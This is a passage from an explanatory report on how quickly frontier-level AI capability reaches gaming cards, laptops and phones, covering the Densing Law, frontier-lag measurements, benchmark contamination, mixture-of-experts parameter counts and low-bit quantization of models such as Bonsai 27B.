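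The table does the same for smaller devices. At 5.3 bits per weight, 32 billion parameters take 21 GB and fit on a 32 GB graphics card. For laptops, the table uses 15 billion parameters, which fit in 10 GB, and for phones it uses an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. All times are in months after a 1,000-billion-parameter model first reaches the target ability.

| Halving time | 32 billion (gaming card) | 15 billion (16 GB laptop) | 8 billion (flagship phone) |
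|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 17 | 21 | 24 |
| 5 months | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 7 months | 35 | 42 | 49 |
| 12 months | 60 | 73 | 84 |

If a model appears in October 2026, one that performs as well will fit on the gaming card in March 2028 at the fastest rate in the table and in October 2031 at the slowest. The choice of device affects the date less than the halving time does. The phone needs two more halvings than the gaming card, which take seven months at the fastest rate, while doubling the halving time from 3.5 months to 7 delays the gaming card's date by 17 months. Each month added to the halving time delays the gaming card's date by five months and the phone's by seven.

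The halving time has changed before. Xiao and colleagues used MMLU alone to look further back, and found a slope of 0.0048 per day before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and 0.0073 afterwards. Density therefore doubled every 144 days in the earlier period. They credit the acceleration to greater investment and to the growing number of good open-weight models that researchers could build on. They expect the law to hold "for a considerable period" because the investment will continue, and they think AI systems that do their own research could make density grow even faster. By the same reasoning, a fall in investment would slow that growth.

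The wait also depends on the starting model. The law describes the densest model of each period, and the largest models are often less dense. Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open-weight models of 2024 but far from the densest, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training such a large model fully. If the 1,000-billion-parameter model is half as dense as the densest model of its day, developers can already match it with 500 billion parameters. That leaves four halvings at 3.5 months each, which shortens the wait from 17 months to 14.

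Xiao and colleagues combine their law with an estimate that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 2.1 years. They conclude that the effective size of the largest model a chip can run doubles every 88 days. Better hardware contributes little to that rate, and even that small contribution may be overstated for personal devices, because the estimate covers computing power but not memory.

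### Why cheaper training doesn't guarantee smaller models

Other researchers measure progress by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. The study comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and Google DeepMind, which funded it.

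They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the score follows an S-shaped curve on either side. They then relate capability to training compute F, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

C = k·ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods. Ho and colleagues estimate it by comparing models of different sizes within the same Llama generation, which share a training recipe. The term b represents the quality of the methods. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year, or by half every 4.6 months, which looks close to the Densing Law.

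The agreement doesn't mean much, because the estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 1 and Llama 2 families give yearly reductions of about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, Ho and colleagues report a range from 1-fold, which is no progress, to 50-fold, which halves the requirement about every two months. Their central estimate rises to ninefold when they follow the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not these were the most capable.

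Even an exact figure wouldn't give a rate for memory. Training compute is roughly

F ≈ 6 × N × D

so it depends on training tokens as well as parameters. If F falls sixfold because developers need only a sixth of the parameters, memory falls sixfold. If they need a sixth of the tokens, memory doesn't change. If the saving is split evenly, parameters fall by √6, or about 2.4 times a year. Their halving time is then 9.3 months, and the trip from 1,000 billion parameters to 32 billion takes almost four years.

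The memory a model needs can also fall while training compute rises. Training an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Training a 65B model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.5 × 10²³, but the model needs eight times the memory. A company that expects people to run its model on laptops has good reason to use the extra compute. The sixfold figure is a better guide to how soon a developer with a smaller budget can reproduce a capability than to how soon that capability will fit on a laptop.

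This estimate is less useful for small models for two more reasons. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, because a student model's training total doesn't include the compute spent on its larger teacher, but distillation is an important way to improve small models. They also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. They say the savings might be larger at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check. If the savings do grow with scale, a rate measured on frontier models would overstate progress on models that fit on a phone.

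### Newer models and different tests

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, provides the most direct check on models released after April 2025. He asked 1,400 questions about facts that range from well known to very obscure, such as the year a small museum opened or the field in which a little-cited computer scientist works. He then compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 with the formula

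accuracy = β₀ + β₁·log₁₀(N) + β₂·months

The last term shows whether newer models do better than older ones of the same size. In Li's data, doubling a model's parameters adds about 4.5 percentage points, so under the Densing Law a model of fixed size should gain 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or about 1.3 a month. Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. At that rate, the parameters needed would take almost three years to halve. Even at the top of the interval, one halving would take about 14 months and five would take more than five and a half years. The interval also includes zero, which would mean the parameters needed for these facts are not falling.

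Li says this falsifies the law. Benjamin and Lawrence reply that the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts, and that Li has shown only that it doesn't hold for his questions. They are right that his result doesn't refute the law for mathematics or programming. But one of the law's five benchmarks, MMLU, tests knowledge, and popular versions of the law seldom include an exception for facts.

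Li told Benjamin and Lawrence that he had produced his paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days and had published them without any review. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong and found that the code scored models differently from the method described in the paper. Correcting these problems changed his estimates of the size of closed models by large factors, but the result about time still held. They accounted for differences between developers and model families, removed the models that Li had used to sort questions by difficulty, and tried both scoring methods. The monthly gain always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. Li has since revised the scoring and many of the questions, and the figures above come from his revised version.

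Li also collected developers' reported scores on standard benchmarks and measured the gain over time among models of the same size. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Benchmark | Open-weight models | Gain per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
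| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 points |
| Li's rare facts | 100 | 0.13 points |

The gain is large for hard science questions and close to zero for plain recall, which supports the idea that models of a given size keep improving at reasoning, although the recall result, on SimpleQA, comes from only ten models. The table doesn't establish a 3.5-month halving time, though Li says the GPQA result is exactly what the Densing Law predicts. To calculate a halving time from a monthly gain, you also need to know how much scores on the same test rise with model size. On GPQA Diamond, 1.99 points a month matches a halving time of 3.5 months if a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 23 points. On MMLU, 0.58 points a month matches it only if a tenfold increase adds about 7 points. If the increase adds twice that, the halving time on MMLU is seven months.

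Part of the GPQA gain probably comes from models that write a long chain of thought before answering. Xiao and colleagues left such reasoning out of their study and suggested that a later version of density should count the computation used to produce an answer. For a memory-limited device, a fair version would also have to count the KV cache.

Li fits one line to the whole period, so the fit could hide a slowdown that began after April 2025. Individual comparisons vary too much to show whether there was one. At the Densing Law's rate, the reduction in Osman's Qwen example would have taken about 14 months. It took two or three, but the example holds only for some coding tests, so the same pair of models can be well ahead of the trend on one test and behind it on another.

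### Contamination and practice for the test

A model may score well on a benchmark because its training data contained the test questions. This is called contamination, and it would inflate density, which is calculated from benchmark scores. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit the problem by leaving out instruction-tuned models, whose tuning data may resemble the tests. They admit that many developers now include such data in pretraining, so base models are affected too. They propose using newly written benchmarks in future.

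New questions wouldn't solve the whole problem. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes how developers who know what kinds of task a benchmark contains train their models on similar ones, without cheating or using leaked questions. The paper argues that this distorts comparisons between models, because some have been trained more on such tasks than others.

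If newer models have had more practice on the tests, they will look denser without being more capable at anything else. This could change the trend considerably, because a forecast of five halvings assumes a constant rate. A model can learn the format of a multiple-choice test only once, so any part of the past increase in density that came from practice won't repeat. Researchers could measure this effect by giving old and new models the same practice before testing them and then recalculating the densities.

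### Distillation from larger models

The preprint's evidence suggests that distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, does not drive the trend. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from. Llama-3.2-1B and 3B and a 4B version of Llama 3.1 all came from Llama-3.1-8B through distillation and pruning, which removes parts of a network. Gemma-2-2B and 9B came from a 27B model. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The others had lost a larger share of their effective size than of their parameters.

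The researchers suspect that the developers trained these small models too little after compressing them. If so, the results show how developers used distillation in 2024 but are weak evidence of what distillation can do. The sample is also small and contains no models distilled from a larger model's long reasoning.

When a small model learns from a larger one, density counts only the small model's parameters. That is the right choice for memory, because only the small model has to fit on the user's laptop. But density doesn't reflect that someone has to build the larger model first.

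### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active, and its density can change several times over depending on which is used. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and performs like a 600-billion-parameter reference model. Its density is 1 based on total parameters and about 16 based on active parameters. That 16-fold difference is four doublings, or 14 months of progress under the Densing Law, but the model needs the same amount of memory whichever count is used.

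Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters predict its knowledge of rare facts better than its active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Benjamin and Lawrence think this exaggerates the difference, because most active counts in the sample are between 10 and 40 billion, too narrow a range for a good fit. In the original data, the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence still conclude that on these questions a mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters behaves like a dense model of that size rather than one with 37 billion.

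Active parameters may matter more for reasoning, since they determine how much computation goes into each token. But the halving time for active parameters doesn't determine when a model will fit in memory, so a forecast about a 16 GB laptop needs the trend in total parameters, even if the model that fits is a mixture of experts.

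## How far models on consumer hardware trail the frontier

The frontier lag is how long it takes before people can match a frontier model's performance on their own machines. In 2025 it was 6 to 12 months for a good gaming PC, judging by benchmark scores. The halving times in the last section, which measure how fast models shrink, would suggest a longer lag.

### Measuring a lag

Researchers measure how far a type of model trails the frontier by counting the months between when any model first reached a given score and when a model of that type did. OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of the time. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to match it on a single gaming graphics card was Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which scored 53 and came out on 29 July 2025, so the lag at that level was almost eight months.

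This lag is the time a small model took to match an earlier frontier score. By July 2025 OpenAI's o3 had scored 67, and nobody could know then how long a small model would take to match that. Using the lag as a forecast assumes that future lags will be as long as past ones.

A model can also be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable, if the frontier is moving fast. Using a 2026 version of the index, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

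### Models that fit on one gaming card

In its August 2025 study of gaming cards, Epoch counted only models that fit entirely in the memory of Nvidia's best gaming card of the day. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of 4-bit builds, plus 6.6 GiB of cache for about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB of overhead. It therefore limited models to 28 billion parameters in the era of the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion in the era of the 32 GB RTX 5090.

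For each of four measures, Epoch fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the best scores of any model. It then averaged the distance between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags come from overlapping tests, because the index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. LMArena instead asks visitors to its website to compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating like a chess player's. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LMArena is consistent with that warning, although votes have biases too.

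On LMArena, small models gained 125 points a year from 2023 to 2025, while the frontier gained 80. In August 2025, the best small model in Epoch's data was 79 points behind GPT-5, a gap that would close in about 21 months at those rates. The two trends can't both continue past that point, because a small model that beat every other model would itself be the frontier.

Epoch's memory rule assumes too much cache per token and too few tokens for a reasoning model. Its cache allowance is about 845 KiB per token, over six times the 128 KiB in the earlier example. Models whose attention heads share keys and values need much less, so more than 40 billion parameters might fit. The rule assumes only 8,000 tokens, while Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output. Epoch would allow 15 GiB of cache for that length, which would cut the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters.

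Epoch also took its scores from leaderboards and developers rather than testing the 4-bit versions itself. If those sources ran the models at higher precision, the measured lag doesn't include any ability the models lose when compressed to 4 bits.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research that runs to late October 2026, includes no newer edition of the study. Scores that Epoch published in May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allow a rough update. A hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters, few enough to fit on an RTX 5090 under Epoch's rule, came out in late February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, with 147.3. This gives a lag of about ten months, within Epoch's original range, but the uncertainty in the Qwen score could move it by several months either way.

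### Why the lag is shorter than the halving time suggests

Shrinking a model the size of GLM-5.2 from 744 billion parameters to 40 billion takes more than four halvings, or about 15 months at the Densing Law's rate. But in October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models of any size were three months behind the frontier, and its estimate for models that run on gaming cards was about seven months on most measures. The difference of about four months is only enough time for barely more than one halving.

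The lag is short partly because a developer can train small and large models at about the same time with the same new methods, or distil the small one from the large one as soon as the large one works. The lower density of the largest models, such as Llama-3.1-405B, also shortens the lag. If developers tune small models to the benchmarks, the lag in real ability is longer than seven months.

Epoch also credits better graphics cards with helping consumer models keep up. The size of model these cards can run rose from 28 billion to 40 billion parameters, which is equivalent to nearly two months of progress at the Densing Law's rate. Another such increase may take longer because memory is expensive in 2026.

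The choice between these methods affects the forecasts. If Epoch's estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag still holds, a model that matches Fable 5 on benchmarks will run on a 32 GB card by about June 2027, half a year before Jin's deadline.

### Open-weight models of any size

People often quote a shorter lag for open-weight models in general. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

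The lag depends on the task. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 performs as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. In a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models were about 7 months behind.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of the difference could come from faulty setups at the outside companies that host open-weight models for private tests, which can lower a model's score. But the comparison also suggests that developers train their models towards public tests. If small models are affected equally, Epoch's seven-month lag for models on a gaming card would grow to more than a year.

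These figures don't measure the lag for consumer hardware, because the best open-weight models are far too big to run on it. GLM-5.2 would fill the memory of about a dozen RTX 5090 cards. The open-weight lag is how long a company with its own servers must wait for a model that matches the frontier. Once that model is out, other developers can start to study it and distil it into smaller models that could run on a laptop.

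### What runs on a phone

The best recent evidence on phones, which Epoch's study doesn't cover, comes from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026). It gives the first results of the benchmark Artificial Analysis launched in August for models under 8 GB. The benchmark averages five tests: MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, AA-Omniscience, BFCL and IFBench. Half the AA-Omniscience score is for correct answers and half for avoiding made-up ones. BFCL tests whether a model picks the right software tool, uses it over several turns and declines when no tool fits. IFBench checks whether an answer follows precise instructions, such as a word count.

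According to its *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs every test on the compressed build that a phone would load, at 4 bits or fewer. This avoids the main weakness of Epoch's scores.

Of the 41 builds in the launch results, 33 ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Two models with about three billion parameters each shared the top average of 63. The table compares them with a 9B model under different limits on output length.

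| Model | 16K tokens | 64K tokens | One minute | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 65 | 18 | 4.0 GB |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 64 | 38 | 2.3 GB |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 61 | 64 | 14 | 6.9 GB |

With one minute per answer, Nanbeige4.2-3B rarely finishes its reasoning, because it writes 14 tokens a second on the phone and so gets only about 850 tokens. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture of experts with about a billion active parameters, has the highest score in the one-minute column at 47, well below the headline 63. Artificial Analysis suggests that a minute may be closer to what phone users will tolerate.

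The 9B model's 6.9 GB is also more than the 6 GB that PrismML says is available for a model on an iPhone. PrismML's figure may be slightly too low, or the available memory may depend on how the app is set up.

Qwen3.5 9B scores 79% on GPQA Diamond with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it runs out of tokens on 29% of its answers across the benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to reach 79% was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and GPT-5 scored 85% that August. So a model that fits on a phone in August 2026 does as well on these questions as the best model did 18 months earlier. The lag is shorter if you count from the date Alibaba released Qwen3.5 9B.

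Other tests show a much larger gap. Artificial Analysis left out Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA, which consist of long, multi-step tasks, because small models rarely finish them and score near zero. Small models also recall facts poorly. The best phone model on AA-Omniscience, Ornith-1.0-9B, answers 15% of the questions correctly.

LFM2.5-2.6B is better at avoiding a wrong answer when it can't give a correct one. It gives a wrong answer to 21% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, compared with 67% for Nanbeige4.2-3B and 99% for one version of Qwen3.5 9B. Gawronsky claims that the cognitive core has arrived without including this kind of measurement, which varies widely between models with similar average scores.

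### How many ordinary questions a local model can answer

Benchmarks are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tried to estimate how much ordinary use could move from data centres to personal devices. The researchers, from Stanford and the company Together AI, collected just over a million queries. About half were real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning questions. They ran these on more than 20 "local" models and compared the results with those of frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also measured the power each chip used:

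intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power in watts

Local models could answer 88.7% of the queries successfully, counting only the best local model for each query. To match this, a user would need all the models on the device and a perfect way of choosing between them. Choosing the best model afterwards also means that lucky guesses raise the score. If ten models guessed independently on a question with ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, at least one would be right 65% of the time. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it helps explain how the local models together beat the three frontier models on three of the four sets of questions.

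The best single local model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 71.4%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call it local because it has fewer than 20 billion active parameters, but it has about 120 billion in total. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes 60 GB of memory, so it needs an expensive machine such as the 128 GB Mac they mention. Models that fit on an ordinary laptop scored lower, with Qwen3-14B at 60.0%, Qwen3-8B at 57.5% and Qwen3-4B at 49.6%.

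Success on the chat prompts is also defined generously. Another language model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a tie counted as a success. The main results cover only single questions, not follow-ups or long tasks.

The study's trend over time has the same problem with memory. The share of queries that the best local model could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. Intelligence per watt rose by a factor of 5.3, or about 2.3 per year, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. But the 2025 share almost exactly matches gpt-oss-120b's score, while the older models in the comparison were Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mixtral takes about 23 GB at 4 bits, so some of the improvement came from allowing a model more than twice as large, and the gain on a laptop with fixed memory would have been smaller.

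### The argument that small models will catch up

The lags so far are measurements, and they don't explain why the gap should shrink or persist. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson and his MIT colleagues Hans Gundlach and Jayson Lynch give a theoretical reason to expect it to close. They start from a standard relation between training compute C and loss:

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀

Here L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and α is about 0.155. Because α is small, each reduction in loss takes far more compute than the one before.

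They then compare two developers who start with the same $1,000 budget. One spends $1,000 on every new model (the "meek" developer), while the other raises spending 3.57 times a year. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make compute go 2.8 times as far. The difference in loss after t years is

gap(t) = A·[(g_a·g_h)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A·[(g_a·g_h·g_i)^t·C₀]^(−α)

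where C₀ is the initial compute and g_a, g_h and g_i are the yearly growth factors for algorithms, hardware and investment. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. It first widens, because the big spender's loss falls faster, and peaks after

t = ln[ln(g_a·g_h·g_i) ÷ ln(g_a·g_h)] ÷ (α·ln g_i)

With these numbers, the loss difference peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, even though the big spender is by then spending over a hundred billion times as much. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

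The argument applies to a fixed budget, which buys more computation every year, but someone who already owns a 16 GB laptop still has only 16 GB of memory. That limits the number of parameters N, so the small model's loss stays above the floor a·N^(−α) from the last section, while the frontier's loss keeps falling as its models grow. The gap then settles at a·N^(−α) instead of zero, unless better methods keep making each parameter more useful.

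Thompson and his colleagues also model people who spend a fixed amount to run a model. Based on falling prices, they assume that the effective model size these people can afford grows ninefold a year. As with Altman's figure for prices, much of that gain may not apply when memory is the limit. They also cite an estimate that better training has raised the effective amount of data about ten times as fast as the effective number of parameters. If that is right, most algorithmic progress helps developers train more cheaply and does little for people who are short of memory. The Densing Law's evidence suggests otherwise, at least for reasoning benchmarks.

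Scores for models in a fixed price range converged with the best scores overall. The results were inconclusive when models were grouped by parameter count, though the gap with the best models looked constant or possibly wider.

Epoch's gaming-card data give some support to convergence on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond. The best small model trailed the frontier by 16 points in May 2024, 17.5 in December and 13 in August 2025. The gap rose and then fell, as predicted, but these are only three snapshots, and frontier models had less room to improve as their scores neared 100%.

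### Where the gap may keep growing

The same MIT group has since narrowed its claim. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute C (more slowly than log log C, provided that its growth is well behaved). Chess has both kinds of measure. A cheap phone can beat the world champion, so extra computing power no longer matters against human players, but it still helps one engine beat another.

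Long autonomous work belongs with the measures that have no limit. If any error ruins the task, as in the earlier 200-step example, and each step fails with probability ε, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability q is

n ≈ −ln(q) ÷ ε

Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the longest task ten times as long, however small the error rate already was.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses to track progress. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months, and that a developer with a fixed budget since GPT-4 moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their formulas give these values:

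| | October 2026 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier time horizon | 7 hours | 318 hours |
| Fixed-budget time horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Frontier success on a one-hour task | 84% | 99% |
| Fixed-budget success on a one-hour task | 50% | 86% |

The gap on one-hour tasks falls from 34 points to 13, while the gap in time horizon grows from 6 hours to 310. Fogelson and colleagues call their curves stylised estimates, not forecasts. If the frontier advanced faster, the gap in hours would grow more quickly.

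Scores on the ECI, a scale with no upper limit, show no narrowing of the gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in May 2026, though a one-point change could easily be noise. The best score rose from 154.2 in December 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap was wider for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which fits on a gaming card and was almost 12 points behind the best closed model when it came out.

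Small models can still reach a fixed target while the gap grows, but they may take longer. In the calculation above, the fixed-budget developer reaches the frontier's October 2026 horizon in about September 2029, almost three years late. The measured lags are much shorter, probably because companies that make small models keep raising their training budgets. Epoch AI reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

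## Storing each weight in fewer bits

The quickest way to fit a model on a smaller device is to store its existing weights in fewer bits. In July 2026 PrismML released a version of a 27B model that uses little more than one bit per weight and runs on an iPhone. A model compressed this much loses some ability, and how much it loses depends on the task, the rounding method and how much information the original weights had to store.

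### Quantizing four weights

Take four weights, 0.28, −0.70, 0.13 and 0.44, and store them at 4 bits each.

1. Choose a group of weights that will share a scale. Here the group is all four. Many real formats use 128.
2. Compute the scale. Four bits allow 16 different codes, and a simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight, ignoring its sign, is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1.
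3. Divide each weight by the scale and round. The results 2.8, −7, 1.3 and 4.4 become 3, −7, 1 and 4.
4. Store these whole numbers in 4 bits each, and the scale once in 16 bits.
5. When the model runs, multiply each code by the scale. This restores 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.4.

No weight has moved by more than 0.04. The storage cost is

bits per weight = bits per code + 16 ÷ weights in the group

The scale adds 4 bits per weight in a group of four, which cancels a third of the 12 bits saved, but only an eighth of a bit per weight in a group of 128.

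Outliers, the few weights much larger than their neighbours, cause most of the rounding problems. If the second weight were −7.0 instead of −0.70, the scale would be 1.0, and the other three weights would round to zero. Smaller groups limit this error to fewer weights but require storing more scales. Some methods store the outliers separately at higher precision, and others multiply the weights by a rotation matrix that spreads large values across many positions.

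### Correcting the errors after training

A developer can do better than rounding each weight to the nearest code by trying to preserve the output of the whole layer. GPTQ, a widely used method, runs sample text through the model and rounds the weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns it hasn't rounded yet to offset the error. Suppose the weights 0.13 and 0.44 always receive the same input, so that only their sum, 0.57, affects the output. Rounding them separately gives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, an error of 0.07. GPTQ would round 0.13 to 0.1, add the lost 0.03 to the second weight, and round the resulting 0.47 to 0.5. The sum is then 0.6, an error of 0.03.

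AWQ, another popular method, identifies the input channels that matter most to the output. It multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This leaves the calculation unchanged but makes the rounding finer for those weights.

*ThinkBit*, a Microsoft study by Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), reports that most quantization methods are close to lossless at three to four bits per weight and degrade sharply at two. The figures in PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* show a similar drop for Qwen3.6 27B, the Alibaba model that PrismML compressed. The model averages 85.1 over 15 benchmarks at 16 bits per weight and 85.0 in a conventional build at 5.2 bits. A build labeled "2-bit", which actually averages 2.8 bits, scores 72.7.

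That build scores 89 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 93 for the original. On the 2026 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, the score falls from 93 to 57.5, a loss that someone who tried a few quick questions could easily miss.

### Training with rounding

In quantization-aware training, a model is trained with rounded weights. Ordinary training doesn't work with rounding, because a small change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value, and therefore the model's output, the same. Developers solve this by keeping a high-precision copy of each weight. The model computes its output with the rounded weights, and the training algorithm updates the high-precision copies as though there had been no rounding. When a copy crosses the midpoint between two allowed values, the rounded weight changes.

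Sukthanker and Cameron's experiments show how much this kind of repair can recover. They compressed Qwen3-1.7B to an average of about two bits per weight. The original model scored 91 on MATH-500. With carefully chosen codes but no training of the whole model, the compressed version scored 15. Freezing every code and training almost only the scales, which make up less than 1% of the model, raised the score to about 47. Further training on complete chains of thought raised it to 73.

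Their tests also cast doubt on how researchers usually judge low-bit models. When they left out individual stages of their method, the average over seven standard language tests stayed within 1.5 points, but the MATH-500 score fell from 43 to between 28 and 37. Many of the failures came from models that never finished reasoning, which also drains the battery on a phone. The original model finished its reasoning 99% of the time, while some widely downloaded 2-bit builds did so only about half the time.

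### From BitNet to one bit per weight

In ternary models, each weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a scale. BitNet b1.58, from Microsoft researchers, made the idea popular in 2024. The 1.58 in its name is approximately log₂ 3, the number of bits of information in a choice among three options. BitNet's scale is the average absolute value of the weights. For the four weights above, the scale is 0.39, and the weights become 0.39, −0.39, 0 and 0.39. Multiplying a number by −1, 0 or +1 only requires subtracting it, skipping it or adding it.

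BitNet's developers trained with ternary weights from the start, which takes a lot of compute. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes their two-billion-parameter model, trained on four trillion tokens, as the only sizeable ternary model publicly available when the Litespark research began. Converting a finished model takes far less compute. *RoleQ* (2026) converted an 8B Qwen model to ternary weights at 1.59 bits per weight in three to four hours on a single type of data-centre chip, though it compares the result mainly with other ternary conversions. It also reports that the released code for one rival "ternary" method keeps more than 4 bits per weight in memory.

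A binary model drops the zero, so each weight needs only a sign. In the example, 0.13 would become 0.39, three times its true value. PrismML's 1-bit models use one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights. A group therefore takes 128 sign bits plus 16 bits for the scale, or 144 bits, and

144 ÷ 128 = 1.125 bits per weight

The same calculation for ternary weights gives 1.585 + 0.125 = 1.71 bits per weight. PrismML counts 27.3 billion language weights in Bonsai 27B, so these figures give 3.8 GB for the binary version and 5.8 GB for the ternary version. PrismML lists their sizes as 3.9 and 5.9 GB.

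The ternary figure is an ideal that current software doesn't reach. The software stores each ternary value in 2 bits, which raises the actual storage to 2.125 bits per weight and the total size to 7.2 GB. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* gives a size of 8.5 GB for the version that uses Apple's MLX software. Only the 1-bit version fits in the roughly 6 GB that an iPhone app can use.

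### Bonsai 27B's results

PrismML tested both versions and the original in reasoning mode with the same software and settings. The losses, in brackets, are in points.

| Category | Original, 54 GB | Ternary, 5.9 GB | 1-bit, 3.9 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 (−1.9) | 91.7 (−3.6) |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 (−2.7) | 81.9 (−6.8) |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 (−6.1) | 73.4 (−9.7) |
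| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 (−6.0) | 66.0 (−14.0) |
| Instruction following | 78.4 | 71.8 (−6.6) | 65.8 (−12.6) |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 (−7.4) | 59.6 (−13.0) |
| Overall, 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 (−4.5) | 76.1 (−8.9) |

PrismML says that the ternary and 1-bit versions keep 95% and 90% of the original's performance, and that tool calling "stays within a few points of full precision". The claim about tool calling is fair for the ternary version but not for the 1-bit version, which is meant for phones. The 1-bit version fails about one tool-use task in three, while the original fails one in five. The difference would matter for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. PrismML also lists long coding projects, in which an agent edits many files and tests its own work, as a weakness of this release.

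The loss in mathematics is small partly because some tests are easy. The original model scores 99.4 on MATH-500 and the ternary version scores 99.2, which leaves little room to see a difference. On the 2026 AIME, the score drops from 93.3 for the original to 87.5 for the ternary version, so the share of wrong answers almost doubles.

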